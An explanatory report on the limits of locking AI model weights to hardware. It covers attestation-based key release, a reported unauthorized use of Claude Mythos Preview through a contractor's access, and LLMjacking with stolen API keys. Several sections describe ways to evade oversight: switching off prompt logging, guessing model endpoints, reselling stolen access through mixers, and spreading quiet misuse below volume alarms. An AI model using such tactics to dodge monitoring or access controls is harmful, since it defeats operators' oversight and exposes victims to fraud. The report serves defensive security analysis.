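# Misusing a frontier AI model on the hardware it is locked to

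## What hardware-locked weights control and what they leave open

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using huge amounts of text and other data, and they hold nearly all of the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts every learnable parameter as a weight and puts the files of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes. Inference is the use of a finished model. A program runs a prompt through the weights and returns an output without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data. It changes the model's behavior by changing the weights or attaching a small set of extra ones called an adapter.

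Anyone who copies a model's unencrypted weights can run it anywhere, so developers worry about theft. One defense is to lock the weights to particular hardware. The owner stores these hardware-locked weights encrypted, and a separate service gives the decryption key only to approved chips running approved software. A thief who gets the file without the key can't run the model.

The lock controls where the model runs, but people can still misuse it there. In-place misuse is any forbidden use or modification of a model on its authorized hardware, without exporting the weights. Examples include sending forbidden requests through someone else's account and fine-tuning the model into something its owner never approved. How much in-place misuse the lock can prevent depends on what the key service checks before it releases the key.

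### From encrypted storage to a served answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the process. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage, which can have weaker protection than the rest of the system because the file is unreadable without the key. A key management service stores the key and performs only a few permitted operations with it.

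On the machine that will run the model, a program starts a trusted execution environment, an area the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator, and even its operating system, cannot normally read or alter the code and data inside. During startup, the system computes cryptographic hashes of the software and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes, and these hashes are called the measurement. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement, and this signed report is called the attestation.

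The environment sends the key service its attestation and a newly generated public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the key to the model's weights so that only this environment can decrypt it, and sends back the encrypted key. (There are often two keys, one encrypting the other, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The environment then decrypts the weights and loads the model. The graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic also need protection, and some, like Nvidia's H100, have their own isolation.

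Requests to the model begin only at this stage. They arrive through the inference endpoint, the network interface to the running model. The serving stack is the software that receives each request, runs the model and returns the output.

The program inside the environment is a generic loader that can serve many different models, so its measurement identifies the loader and not the model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the more general point that attesting a particular model version requires including the model file itself in what the system measures, and that not all deployments do this. If each model has its own key, the key service's log can fill some of this gap, since it shows which key the machine requested.

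### The key-release rule

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe this kind of exchange in general terms and give the protection of a machine-learning model as one of its uses. A verifier compares the measurement in the report with a set of reference values, meaning measurements that somebody has already judged acceptable. Let $m$ be the measurement in a report, $s$ the hardware's signature on that report, and $A$ the list of approved measurements. Then the rule is

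$$\text{release the key} \iff \text{valid}(s) \ \text{ and } \ m \in A$$

Let $x$ be a prompt that a user sends after the key is released. The rule cannot depend on $x$, because nobody has typed it when the decision is made. If $w$ denotes the decrypted weights, the model's output is $f_w(x)$, and the same key release precedes every possible $x$. Editing $A$ does not directly restrict prompts either, because its entries are fingerprints of software.

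AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, the documentation for one kind of trusted execution environment in Amazon's cloud, gives a sample policy that lets one named role decrypt with a key if the hash of the software image in a signed attestation equals a given value. A request without a valid attestation fails. The named role belongs to whatever requests the key from the key service. The policy has no field for the person who later sends a prompt, or for what that person wants.

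A machine's state might also change immediately after it produces its report, as Birkholz and colleagues note. The verifier can reduce this risk by sending a random number for the machine to include, which shows that the machine signed the report after the number existed. Even a fresh report describes only the machine's software.

The owner can use the lock to limit misuse indirectly, by approving only a serving stack that checks credentials, logs every request and refuses forbidden ones. A server without that filter gets no key. This is probably the most useful thing a hardware lock can do about misuse, but it guarantees only which filter started. The attestation looks the same whether the filter catches every harmful request or none. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for the scoring of research proposals: attestation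 can show that the approved model ran with the approved scoring rubric, but a badly trained model or a flawed rubric would pass just as easily.

### Three requests to one server

Suppose a developer runs a locked model for business customers, under terms that forbid using it to break into other people's computers. At 9:00 a server starts, sends its attestation and receives the key. At 9:10 an engineer at a customer firm asks the model to look for security flaws in the firm's own payment software, which the terms allow. At 9:20 a colleague, properly logged in, asks how to break into a competitor's network. At 9:30 a stranger who has stolen the engineer's credential sends the engineer's request word for word, planning to rob the firm.

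The same approved code on the same approved server handles all three requests. An auditor who asked for a new attestation after each one would get the same measurement three times. The key service's log has only one entry for that server, from 9:00.

A person or a filter can identify the 9:20 request from the prompt alone. The stranger's request is harder to identify because its text is unobjectionable and its credential is valid. Only circumstances, such as an unfamiliar network address or the engineer's own denial, might reveal it. Such evidence is found in a usage log, which records who ran which model, when, on what input and with what result, and in any connection records the operator keeps.

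### Where an attacker can push

A hardware lock controls where the weights are and which code starts. Passwords and access tokens address who is using the model, though imperfectly. Nothing in the hardware bears on what the model is being used for, and as the 9:30 request shows, sometimes nothing in the prompt does either.

The lock restricts which chips can hold usable weights, but it does not by itself determine which building or country those chips are in. Encrypted copies can be stored anywhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might keep one for years while waiting for a way to decrypt it.

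| Point of compromise | Question it affects | What the attestation shows |
|---|---|---|
| A user's credential | Who | Nothing unusual |
| Serving stack, altered before it starts | Which code | An unapproved measurement, so no key |
| Serving stack, taken over while running | Which code, and potentially the rest | The old, approved measurement |
| Orchestrator | Who, and for what purpose | Nothing unusual, if the jobs go to approved software |
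| Fine-tuning service | For what purpose | The approved training program, without the data |
| Maintenance access | Potentially all four | Depends on what the intruder changes |

The two rows on the serving stack assume that the measurement covers all of it, but some of the software often sits outside the protected environment. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the service provider decrypts the user's prompt before forwarding it to the environment. Anyone who controls that outer software can read or replace prompts without changing any measurement of the software inside.

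The orchestrator, the software that assigns jobs to the machines of a cluster, may also sit outside the environment's boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything beyond that boundary, and ask whether that attacker can reach the weights or the users' data. The assumption is suitably harsh for that question. But an intruder with that much control may not need to read the weights, because they can misuse the model by sending well-formed requests to the approved server, unless the software inside the environment itself checks who is asking.

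The four questions do not fit fine-tuning well. Approved code can train the model for a genuine customer while the weights stay in place, and the model will behave differently afterward. The purpose of the training depends on the data, so a fine-tuning endpoint, the interface through which users submit that data, needs its own controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave fine-tuning out of their design.

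Maintenance access is the most dangerous of the five because it can be used to change the rule for releasing the key. The approved list is only as safe as the accounts that can edit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, edits the key policy and decrypts the weights, which goes beyond misuse to theft. Failing to update the list is also risky. If an old version of the environment has a known flaw and its measurement stays on the list, an attacker can start that version and receive the key without breaking the rule. Debug modes are a separate risk because they relax the isolation so that engineers can look inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs it.

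### What RAND's security levels grade

Pattern Labs and Anthropic grade protection on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways an attacker could steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of increasing capacity. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably stop the matching class. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically, SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND judged that level impossible to reach at the time. Confidential computing, the general name for running software in trusted execution environments, first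 appears at SL4.

RAND's analysis covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It treats misuse of legitimate interfaces as important but out of scope, so a system could in principle reach SL5 and still answer the 9:20 request.

Some of the measures would catch misuse anyway. At SL3, RAND asks developers to limit queries per credential, to monitor and block suspicious prompts (including prompts about dangerous subjects), and to allow no interface that bypasses the monitoring. These measures matter most on the scale for in-place misuse, and they come one level below the hardware lock. If a developer built the lock first and put off the monitoring, the weights would be well guarded, but almost anyone with a password could still misuse the model.

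### How in-place misuse differs from theft

Locking the weights is still worthwhile, because someone who steals them can do much more than someone who misuses the model on the hardware it is locked to. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, according to RAND. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards with relatively few fine-tuning examples and redistribute the result at scale. Someone who manipulates a locked model through prompts may get unsafe behavior for a while, but does not get an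 unrestricted copy.

An attacker who misuses the model in place keeps access only as long as the stolen credential or the foothold in the cluster lasts. But a patient attacker with enough queries could keep an approximation of the model through distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. This doesn't require touching the weights, and Gekker and colleagues regard it as an open problem even for the most secure hardware they can imagine. Harmful output that the model has already produced also can't be recalled.

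The in-place attacker also works on somebody else's machine, where the host may be watching. How much the host can see depends on the system's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a second version of their system in which the user's prompts stay encrypted until they are inside the trusted execution environment, so the host cannot read them. A hospital would want this privacy, but it would also help the colleague at 9:20 avoid detection unless the approved software inside the environment screens and logs the prompts itself.

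The host can also end the session. Gekker and colleagues list emergency measures an AI provider might take: revoking access, isolating inference endpoints, freezing fine-tuning, and rolling back to an earlier version of the model. None of these would work on a stolen copy on the thief's own hardware. The key-release rule is a slow way to end a session because taking a measurement off the approved list stops the next server from starting, but a server that already has the key keeps running until someone shuts it down.

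An attacker who misuses the model in place has one advantage over a thief who steals the weights, because the victim supplies the computing power and the architecture. This is a considerable saving for a model whose weights fill terabytes.

### Custody and international verification

Some researchers hope that locking a model's weights to hardware could support multilateral verification as well as prevent theft. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a proposed device that would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside a tamper-resistant casing, with a very narrow interface to the outside. They suggest it could give countries a basis for checkable commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it. They consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked the module eighth in importance among the field's priorities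 and confidential computing fourth. Gekker and colleagues call such custody "not a complete solution on its own" against abuse, and they expect the full device to be several years from production. They estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies.

The best argument for locking weights to hardware is that it could make complete monitoring possible. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring inference requires monitoring every instance of it, and keeping the weights in a few secured data centers may be the only chance of doing so. A single copy running elsewhere would make the logs incomplete. Locking the weights to hardware limits the number of machines whose records matter, but somebody still has to produce those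 records and make them believable, perhaps with the hardware-signed certificates that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes for tying an output to a particular model and input.

It is unclear how soon any of this could support a treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. On-chip metering of computation, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Cloud providers' billing data are already available and cover chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, but not prompts.

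## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor environment

In April 2026 a handful of people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, for at least two weeks without the company's permission. They sent requests to the running model using access that belonged to someone at one of Anthropic's contractors. No public account describes them copying the weights. The case resembles the stranger's 9:30 request in the earlier example, except that the owner of the credential apparently took part.

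### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic announced the model on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company held the model back because of its skill at attacking computers. In testing, Mythos found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for such exploits overnight and had them by morning. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave access to 12 launch partners, counting itself, and about 40 other organizations.

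That head start depended on keeping everyone else from using the model. But Anthropic also has outside firms evaluate its models, and the group gained access through one of those firms.

### What Bloomberg saw and what its source claimed

The first public report was Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21. It relied on documents and on one unnamed person, who feared reprisal. This person also showed the reporters screenshots and gave them a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is the best evidence because the reporters saw Mythos being used without approval. It doesn't establish when the access began or what the group had been doing with it.

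The evidence for those points is mostly the source's word. The source said that the group got in on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) also relays claims that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models and that it avoided offensive tasks so as not to be noticed. The users belonged to a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models, and reportedly described themselves as curious. All of this is plausible, but people in their position would want others to believe it, and only Anthropic's records, or perhaps the vendor's, could confirm it.

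The person whose access the group used seems to have been a participant rather than a victim. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the group relied on the access of a person who was interviewed by Bloomberg and works for a contractor supporting Anthropic. SiliconANGLE describes the same person as a member of the forum who is employed by a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models.

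The group needed the model's address as well as a credential. It reportedly guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, a software supplier. So security failures at two or more companies may have contributed to the access before anyone tried the contractor's login.

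Anthropic's own statement was much narrower. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic confirmed an investigation but not the access. The remark about its own systems is a little odd if Anthropic was hosting the model, since every request would then have reached one of them. Presumably the company meant that nobody had broken into anything else. A search in December 2026 turned up no published findings from the investigation.

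### Which controls held

As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, the weights stayed where they were. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word "leaked", but it describes people using the model and does not report anyone copying it.

Public evidence doesn't settle which models the vendor had permission to use. Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, because the server should also check whether the credential covers that model. Perhaps the vendor had permission to evaluate Mythos, and unauthorized people used its access. Or perhaps the vendor had permission for other models only, and the server never checked which model a request was for. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry, the technology chief of RunSafe Security, described the group as getting in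 "reportedly by just changing a model name". That is closer to the second explanation, though Fry was passing on what others had reported. If the group did reach other unreleased models, that would also support the second explanation, since a vendor is unlikely to need all of them.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the check on users' identity failed. Anthropic had approved an organization and the organization had given an employee access, but several people whom neither had approved used the model. It is not public whether they shared a password, an access token or something else.

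Nothing public shows that Anthropic's monitoring detected the group first. The access came to light because somebody told Bloomberg, and Anthropic's statement mentions a report but no alert. Anthropic did claim detection in another case, in October 2026, when researchers at Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, the company said that its monitoring had noticed part of this before the researchers reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic could also have noticed the April group and watched it without saying so, so the lack of a similar claim is weak evidence that its monitoring missed the group. Even so, monitoring did not stop the group's two weeks of regular use.

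Anthropic probably could have detected the unauthorized use. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told The Verge that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models (*Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, 2026). He called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the industry has dealt with this kind of problem for 20 years. If the group did avoid hacking tasks, a filter for dangerous prompts would have found very little. The account's behavior would have offered better clues, such as one contractor's login appearing on several unfamiliar networks, or a vendor's first request to a model that nobody had assigned to it.

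An operator that keeps its logs can also look for such clues afterward. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in September 2026 and identified four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The search gives an idea of how much recorded use a developer can review, though it concerned what the models did and was unrelated to the April group.

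The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published on April 21, so revocation had not worked by then. No public source gives the date the access ended, so what happened next can't be judged. An operator can easily cut off one contractor if it knows which one, but otherwise it may have to cut off everybody. In June the White House imposed export restrictions on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

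### Would hardware-locked weights have prevented it?

Locking the weights to approved chips would almost certainly not have stopped the group. No reporter established how Anthropic stored the weights, so they may already have been locked this way. If they were, a server would have started, produced a correct attestation and received the key. The group's request would then have reached the same approved software as a Glasswing partner's, with a working credential.

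Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. His diagnosis is fair but incomplete, because a hardware lock is about as architectural as a control can be, and it would also have let the group in.

The group reportedly found the model by guessing an address in Anthropic's usual format. This suggests that Anthropic, or a cloud provider working for it, hosted the model and that the vendor reached it over the network. If the vendor had instead run its own copy of Mythos, a hardware lock could have helped. The key service could have refused to send the vendor's machines a key, and the lock would have made it much harder for the contractor to steal the weights.

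A lock could also have helped indirectly if Anthropic had approved only a serving stack that checked each user's permissions. The group's requests would have failed if the stack had checked permissions for each model and the vendor's work had not involved Mythos.

### Binding access to a person, a device and a task

A better check would ask more of each request than a valid credential. Suppose the operator defines a task $k$, such as "evaluate this model's coding ability between April 7 and April 17". For that task it lists the people $P_k$ who may work on it, the models $M_k$ they may use and the period $T_k$ in which they may do so. It also lists the devices $D_p$ that belong to each person $p$. A request from person $p$ on device $d$ to model $m$ at time $t$ then has to satisfy

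$$\text{answer} \iff p \in P_k, \quad d \in D_p, \quad m \in M_k \ \text{ and } \ t \in T_k$$

The server applies this rule to every request, whereas the key service applies its own rule only when a server asks for a key.

To bind access to a person, the operator gives each evaluator an individual account and requires a login that is hard to lend, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. Binding access to a device usually relies on a chip in the laptop that generates a private key, which never leaves the chip. The operator records the matching public key, and the server rejects any request without the right signature. A password or token copied to another machine is then useless, which would also reduce the market for stolen access keys. The laptop could also attest to its own software, much as a server does before it receives the weights.

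Binding to a task is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful here, because it addresses the possibility that the vendor's credential worked for any model whose name the group could guess. The table shows how each kind of binding would affect four ways the group could have used the contractor's access.

| What happens | Named person | Enrolled device | Defined task |
|---|---|---|---|
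| Friends log in with the contractor's password | Stops it, if login needs a fingerprint or physical key | Stops it | Limits which models they reach |
| The contractor logs in and gives friends the access token | May not stop it | Stops it | Limits which models they reach |
| The contractor uses a model outside the assignment | Records who did it | Records where | Stops it |
| The contractor asks the friends' questions for them | Records the contractor's name only | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the task is narrow |

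All this would take effort to administer. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he guessed thousands of people at the partner companies had access to Mythos in April, and that he thought a leak was bound to happen. By June, Anthropic was raising the number of organizations with access to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Somebody would have to enroll all those people and their laptops, and remove them when they changed jobs. Much of the model's work also comes from programs that send thousands of prompts with nobody at the keyboard. Nobody is there to give a fingerprint, so the operator would have to rely on checking the machine and the task.

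### What a complicit contractor could still do

The last row of the table is the difficult one. The group reportedly used the model directly, which is closer to the first two rows, and enrolled devices would have stopped that. But a contractor who wants to help friends can sit at an approved laptop, log in properly, ask the friends' questions and pass on the answers. The person, device, model and time are all correct. (An employee of the developer could do the same, probably with fewer obstacles.)

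Unauthorized use is harder when the task is narrow. If the job is to run a fixed set of 500 test prompts, the operator can store a hash of each one in advance and refuse everything else. But evaluators are often paid to try things nobody has thought of, so almost any prompt looks legitimate. The operator could still compare the usage log with the work the vendor delivers. This would flag a contractor who sends 3,000 prompts and hands in results for 500, but it would probably miss one who relays five questions a day for someone else.

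Binding would at least have made the favor slower and riskier, because the friends would have had to wait for the contractor and the log would have had the contractor's name beside every question. That would deter some people, though the log's usefulness depends on who reads it. For later models of this class, Anthropic adopted a policy meant to let it look for patterns of misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an option that lets customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage. When the automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. A bank with a careful security team may well handle this better than Anthropic would, but at a small contractor the alert could go to the person who caused it.

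## Stolen credentials for hosted models

In LLMjacking, someone steals a company's credential for a large language model (LLM), then uses it or sells the access, and the company pays. The company usually doesn't know about the misuse until a bill or an alert arrives. The group that used Mythos, by contrast, apparently had help from the person whose access it used.

The developer or a cloud provider runs a hosted model, and customers send it requests over the network. Customers never have the weights, so a thief who breaks into their systems can steal credentials but not the model.

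### How a stolen key takes over an endpoint

The credential is often an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares the key to a credit card number, because anyone who has it can spend on the account.

The provider's server accepts any request with a working key and returns the answer to whoever sent it. A thief in another country can therefore use a stolen key to query the model through the authorized inference endpoint, without moving the weights. The provider bills the customer for this use.

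Public accounts of LLMjacking don't describe how the providers stored their weights. As in the Mythos case, a hardware lock would have let the requests through unless the serving stack also checked the customer's device.

A company can become a victim without using AI, because a thief with a general cloud credential can sometimes switch on the provider's AI services and use them. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which the victim had never activated the services the thieves used.

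### From one break-in to a resale market

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, when it published the first documented case. Intruders broke into a system through a known software flaw, stole cloud credentials and tried to use them to access Claude models. They had a tool that could test credentials for ten AI services. Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, which would let the operator forward customers' requests using a pool of stolen credentials. Customers would never see the credentials, so the operator could keep selling the same access.

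Sysdig estimated what such a theft could cost. The quota for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who used up the quota in four of the provider's regions all day would cost the victim

$$500 \times 0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = 46{,}080 \ \text{dollars a day}$$

That figure was a worst-case estimate, not an actual bill. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that newer models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day in the worst case. Intruders had also begun enabling models that their victims had not turned on. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests over several months of monitoring, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11.

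The next major case involved harmful content as well as money. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139, and a court let it seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members of the network collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, got around the AI services' safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers made the images.

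These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, though Microsoft also published messages it received about the network. One sender claimed a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Some of the messages apparently came from members trying to blame each other, so that number may be unreliable.

By the winter of 2025–26, the trade had separate specialists for finding, checking and selling access. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security discovered with honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. The sellers charged 40 to 60 percent below retail. Techzine later reported that the average market price of an AI account had doubled during 2026.

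### The Google and Mandiant findings

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transportation. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that some organizations' totals reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. Actual charges had reached Sysdig's worst-case estimate.

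The thieves most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, also ran a fake sign-up page that tricked people into pasting in an active access token. A service issues such a token after someone logs in, so a thief who has one can skip the password and the second login check.

Google calls services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers "LLM Mixers". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a division of labor between the mixers' operators and the people who break in. A mixer called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Google infers from Jet Night's price that it can make a profit only with stolen keys, which is reasonable but doesn't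 prove that every key was stolen.

Mixers also make usage logs less informative. The provider's record shows the victim's account and the mixer's network address, and perhaps only the mixer can link a given prompt to the subscriber who sent it. In another case, the attacker registered a web address resembling that of one of the victim company's internal machines and used it to pass the company's access to a resale operation. The resemblance was presumably meant to make the traffic look ordinary.

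### Seventeen calls a second

Someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, at a cost to the victim of nearly $1 million. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so

$$\frac{500{,}000}{28{,}800} \approx 17 \ \text{calls a second} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = 2 \ \text{dollars a call}$$

The rate is a minimum, because there were more calls than this and less time. The price is slightly too high. Together they come to roughly $35 a second. (TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* has costs reaching six digits in six minutes, which would take about eight times that rate.)

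Two dollars is a lot for one call. At Claude 2's average price in 2024, $2 would have bought 125,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Prices have changed since then, but the calls were probably long, perhaps from coding agents that reread a whole project at every step.

Simple alarms should catch this. The theft ran at $35 a second, so a spending cap of $10,000 a day would have stopped it within five minutes if the provider had enforced the cap in real time. Sugue reports that Google recommends such caps, along with quotas for each model and keys that work only for particular models and uses. The size of the bill suggests that the victim had no effective cap. It may have had an alert, which would have notified someone but not stopped the spending.

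Caps have the drawback of cutting off the company's own programs along with the thief. They also need to cover the whole organization. One intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page, so a limit on each account would have done little.

### A few dangerous requests

An alarm that counts calls is much worse at catching somebody who needs only a few answers. Suppose a company averages 10,000 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and sets an alarm for any 24-hour period with more than 14,000. The table compares the Jet Night supplier with a thief who sends 20 requests a day for help attacking a power company.

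| | Jet Night supplier | Thief with 20 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Extra calls in a day | 500,000 | 20 |
| Extra calls, in standard deviations | 500 | 0.02 |
| Cost at $2 a call | $1 million | $40 |
| Time until the alarm, on an average day | About 4 minutes | Never |

A more sensitive alarm wouldn't solve the problem. To detect 20 extra calls on an average day, the company would have to set the limit below 10,020 calls, which its own traffic would exceed on almost half of all days.

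Thieves have already used stolen keys for small numbers of calls, though apparently just to check that the keys worked. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), from the security company Wiz, describes the use of two stolen keys. Read and McCarthy traced both to one of the security incidents that at least nine providers of tools and computing for AI developers disclosed in October 2026. The thief tested the keys within 30 minutes of stealing them. For the next few days, each key had only 14 to 120 unauthorized calls a day. Both had been in heavy legitimate use, so an alarm based on volume would almost certainly have missed the extra calls. Someone could have asked a few hundred dangerous questions in that time.

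Other details were more suspicious. The keys' normal traffic came from the vendor's infrastructure, but the first test came from a home internet address, so an alarm for unfamiliar addresses could have flagged the first call. The calls on the two keys also ran about a minute apart and came from the same small program. Each customer could see only half of that pattern, but the cloud provider, or an investigator with both customers' records, could see all of it.

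### What the cloud's records contain

An investigator looking into stolen credentials on AWS, Amazon's cloud, can check CloudTrail, a service that records calls to hosted models. Sysdig published examples of these records, which include the account, the key, the time, the network address, the program that made the call and the model, but not the prompt or the answer. A separate invocation log stores both, along with a token count, but only if the customer has turned it on.

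In the first documented case, the thieves checked whether this log was on, and the relay software they apparently used was designed to refuse AWS keys with logging enabled. By September 2024, Sysdig was seeing intruders use stolen credentials to switch the log off. They could do this because logging is a setting in the customer's account, and anyone holding a credential with enough permissions can change it.

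CloudTrail still records calls to the model after someone switches off the prompt log, and it records the switch-off too. A company seldom has a good reason to turn off its own prompt log, so an alarm triggered by that event would be useful. But without the prompts, an investigator can't tell the harmless calls from the dangerous ones.

A hardware lock could help if the provider approves only a serving stack that logs every prompt and gives customers no way to change that. Someone who steals a customer's credential then can't turn off the logging. Some customers would object to a permanent record of their prompts. Protecting that record from later changes also requires tamper-evident logs, which matter most for international agreements.

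### How long the thieves kept access

Few reports give the exact time a victim cut off a stolen key. Read and McCarthy give the best timeline, for one of the two keys they cover. Four days after first testing the key, the thief tried it on models from many developers, and heavy use began a few hours later. The heavy use lasted 30 hours, until someone dealt with the key. It totaled about 800,000 calls, of which about 90 percent succeeded. The thief had working access for more than five days, and for most of that time the traffic was too light to set off a spending alarm.

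The provider's rate limits blocked only about 6 percent of the thief's calls, because the key's permissions let the thief spread the work across regions around the world. The key worked for every model the thief tried except Claude Fable. Read and McCarthy don't explain why. If the account lacked permission for Fable, this was the kind of per-model check that may have been missing in the Mythos case.

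In the Jet Night case, the calls took less than eight hours, but Markovic gives no time for the revocation. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims found the break-ins and canceled their keys, but it evidently found replacements. Revoking a stolen key helps protect the victim, but the mixer's subscribers can move to another stolen key and perhaps to the same model. The victim may also still be at risk because, as David notes, intruders often create accounts and keys of their own.

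### Why money dominates the known cases

Most of the known cases are about money: free use of the model, or resale. This may partly reflect how investigators find them.

| Investigation | How investigators saw the activity | What they learned about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 2024 | Monitoring with prompt logs | About 95% role-play, mostly sexual |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | A company investigation and a lawsuit | Sexual images and resale |
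| Techzine on Pillar Security, 2025–26 | Decoy systems | Scanning, checking and resale |
| Google, 2026 | Responses to break-ins | Resale, AI agents and high-volume use |
| Read and McCarthy, 2026 | Tracing keys stolen from a vendor | High-volume use, purpose unclear |

A company that receives a bill for $1 million will investigate. A company that pays an extra $40 probably won't. Suppose thieves steal 200 keys, use 100 of them heavily and use the other 100 for a few careful questions. If victims discover 90 percent of the heavy use and 5 percent of the quiet use, there will be 95 known cases, and 90 of them will involve heavy use. Quiet misuse would look like a rarity when it was really half the total. (The detection rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

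Sysdig's sample of prompts is better evidence of what people did with the models because it doesn't depend on anyone's bill. But it covers only intruders who didn't check for logging, and those who did may well have had different purposes. Sysdig also found a student at a Russian university using stolen access for a project about chatbots when sanctions made legal access difficult.

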